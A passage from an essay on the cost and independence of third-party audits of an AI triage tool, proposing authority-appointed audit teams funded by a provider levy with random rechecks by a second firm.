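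Better audits also cost more. The fee in the Gujarat experiment was almost twice the usual price, and the researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that plants would accept a levy to pay for it. But the cheaper audits were poor value, because a third of their reassuring results were wrong. Repeating only a sample of audits limits the extra cost. If an audit of the triage tool costs €30,000 and an authority repeats one in five at the same price, the average cost rises by €6,000.

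Distance from the audited company can also make an auditor less effective. An auditor who has followed the triage tool for five years knows which updates caused trouble and which engineer to ask about them, while a newcomer may spend the first month learning this. Critics of OpenAI's assessment programme made a similar point about contact with staff.

This is a good argument against changing auditors often, but not against stopping providers from choosing and paying their own auditors. An authority could appoint the same team for three or four years, pay it from a levy on providers and give it full access to the engineers. A different firm could then recheck a random sample of the team's tests. The team might still become too close to the engineers, and the authority might have its own reasons to want favourable findings, for instance if it had promoted the tool to hospitals. Publishing the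 rechecks would at least let the hospitals see whether the second firm had confirmed the team's findings.
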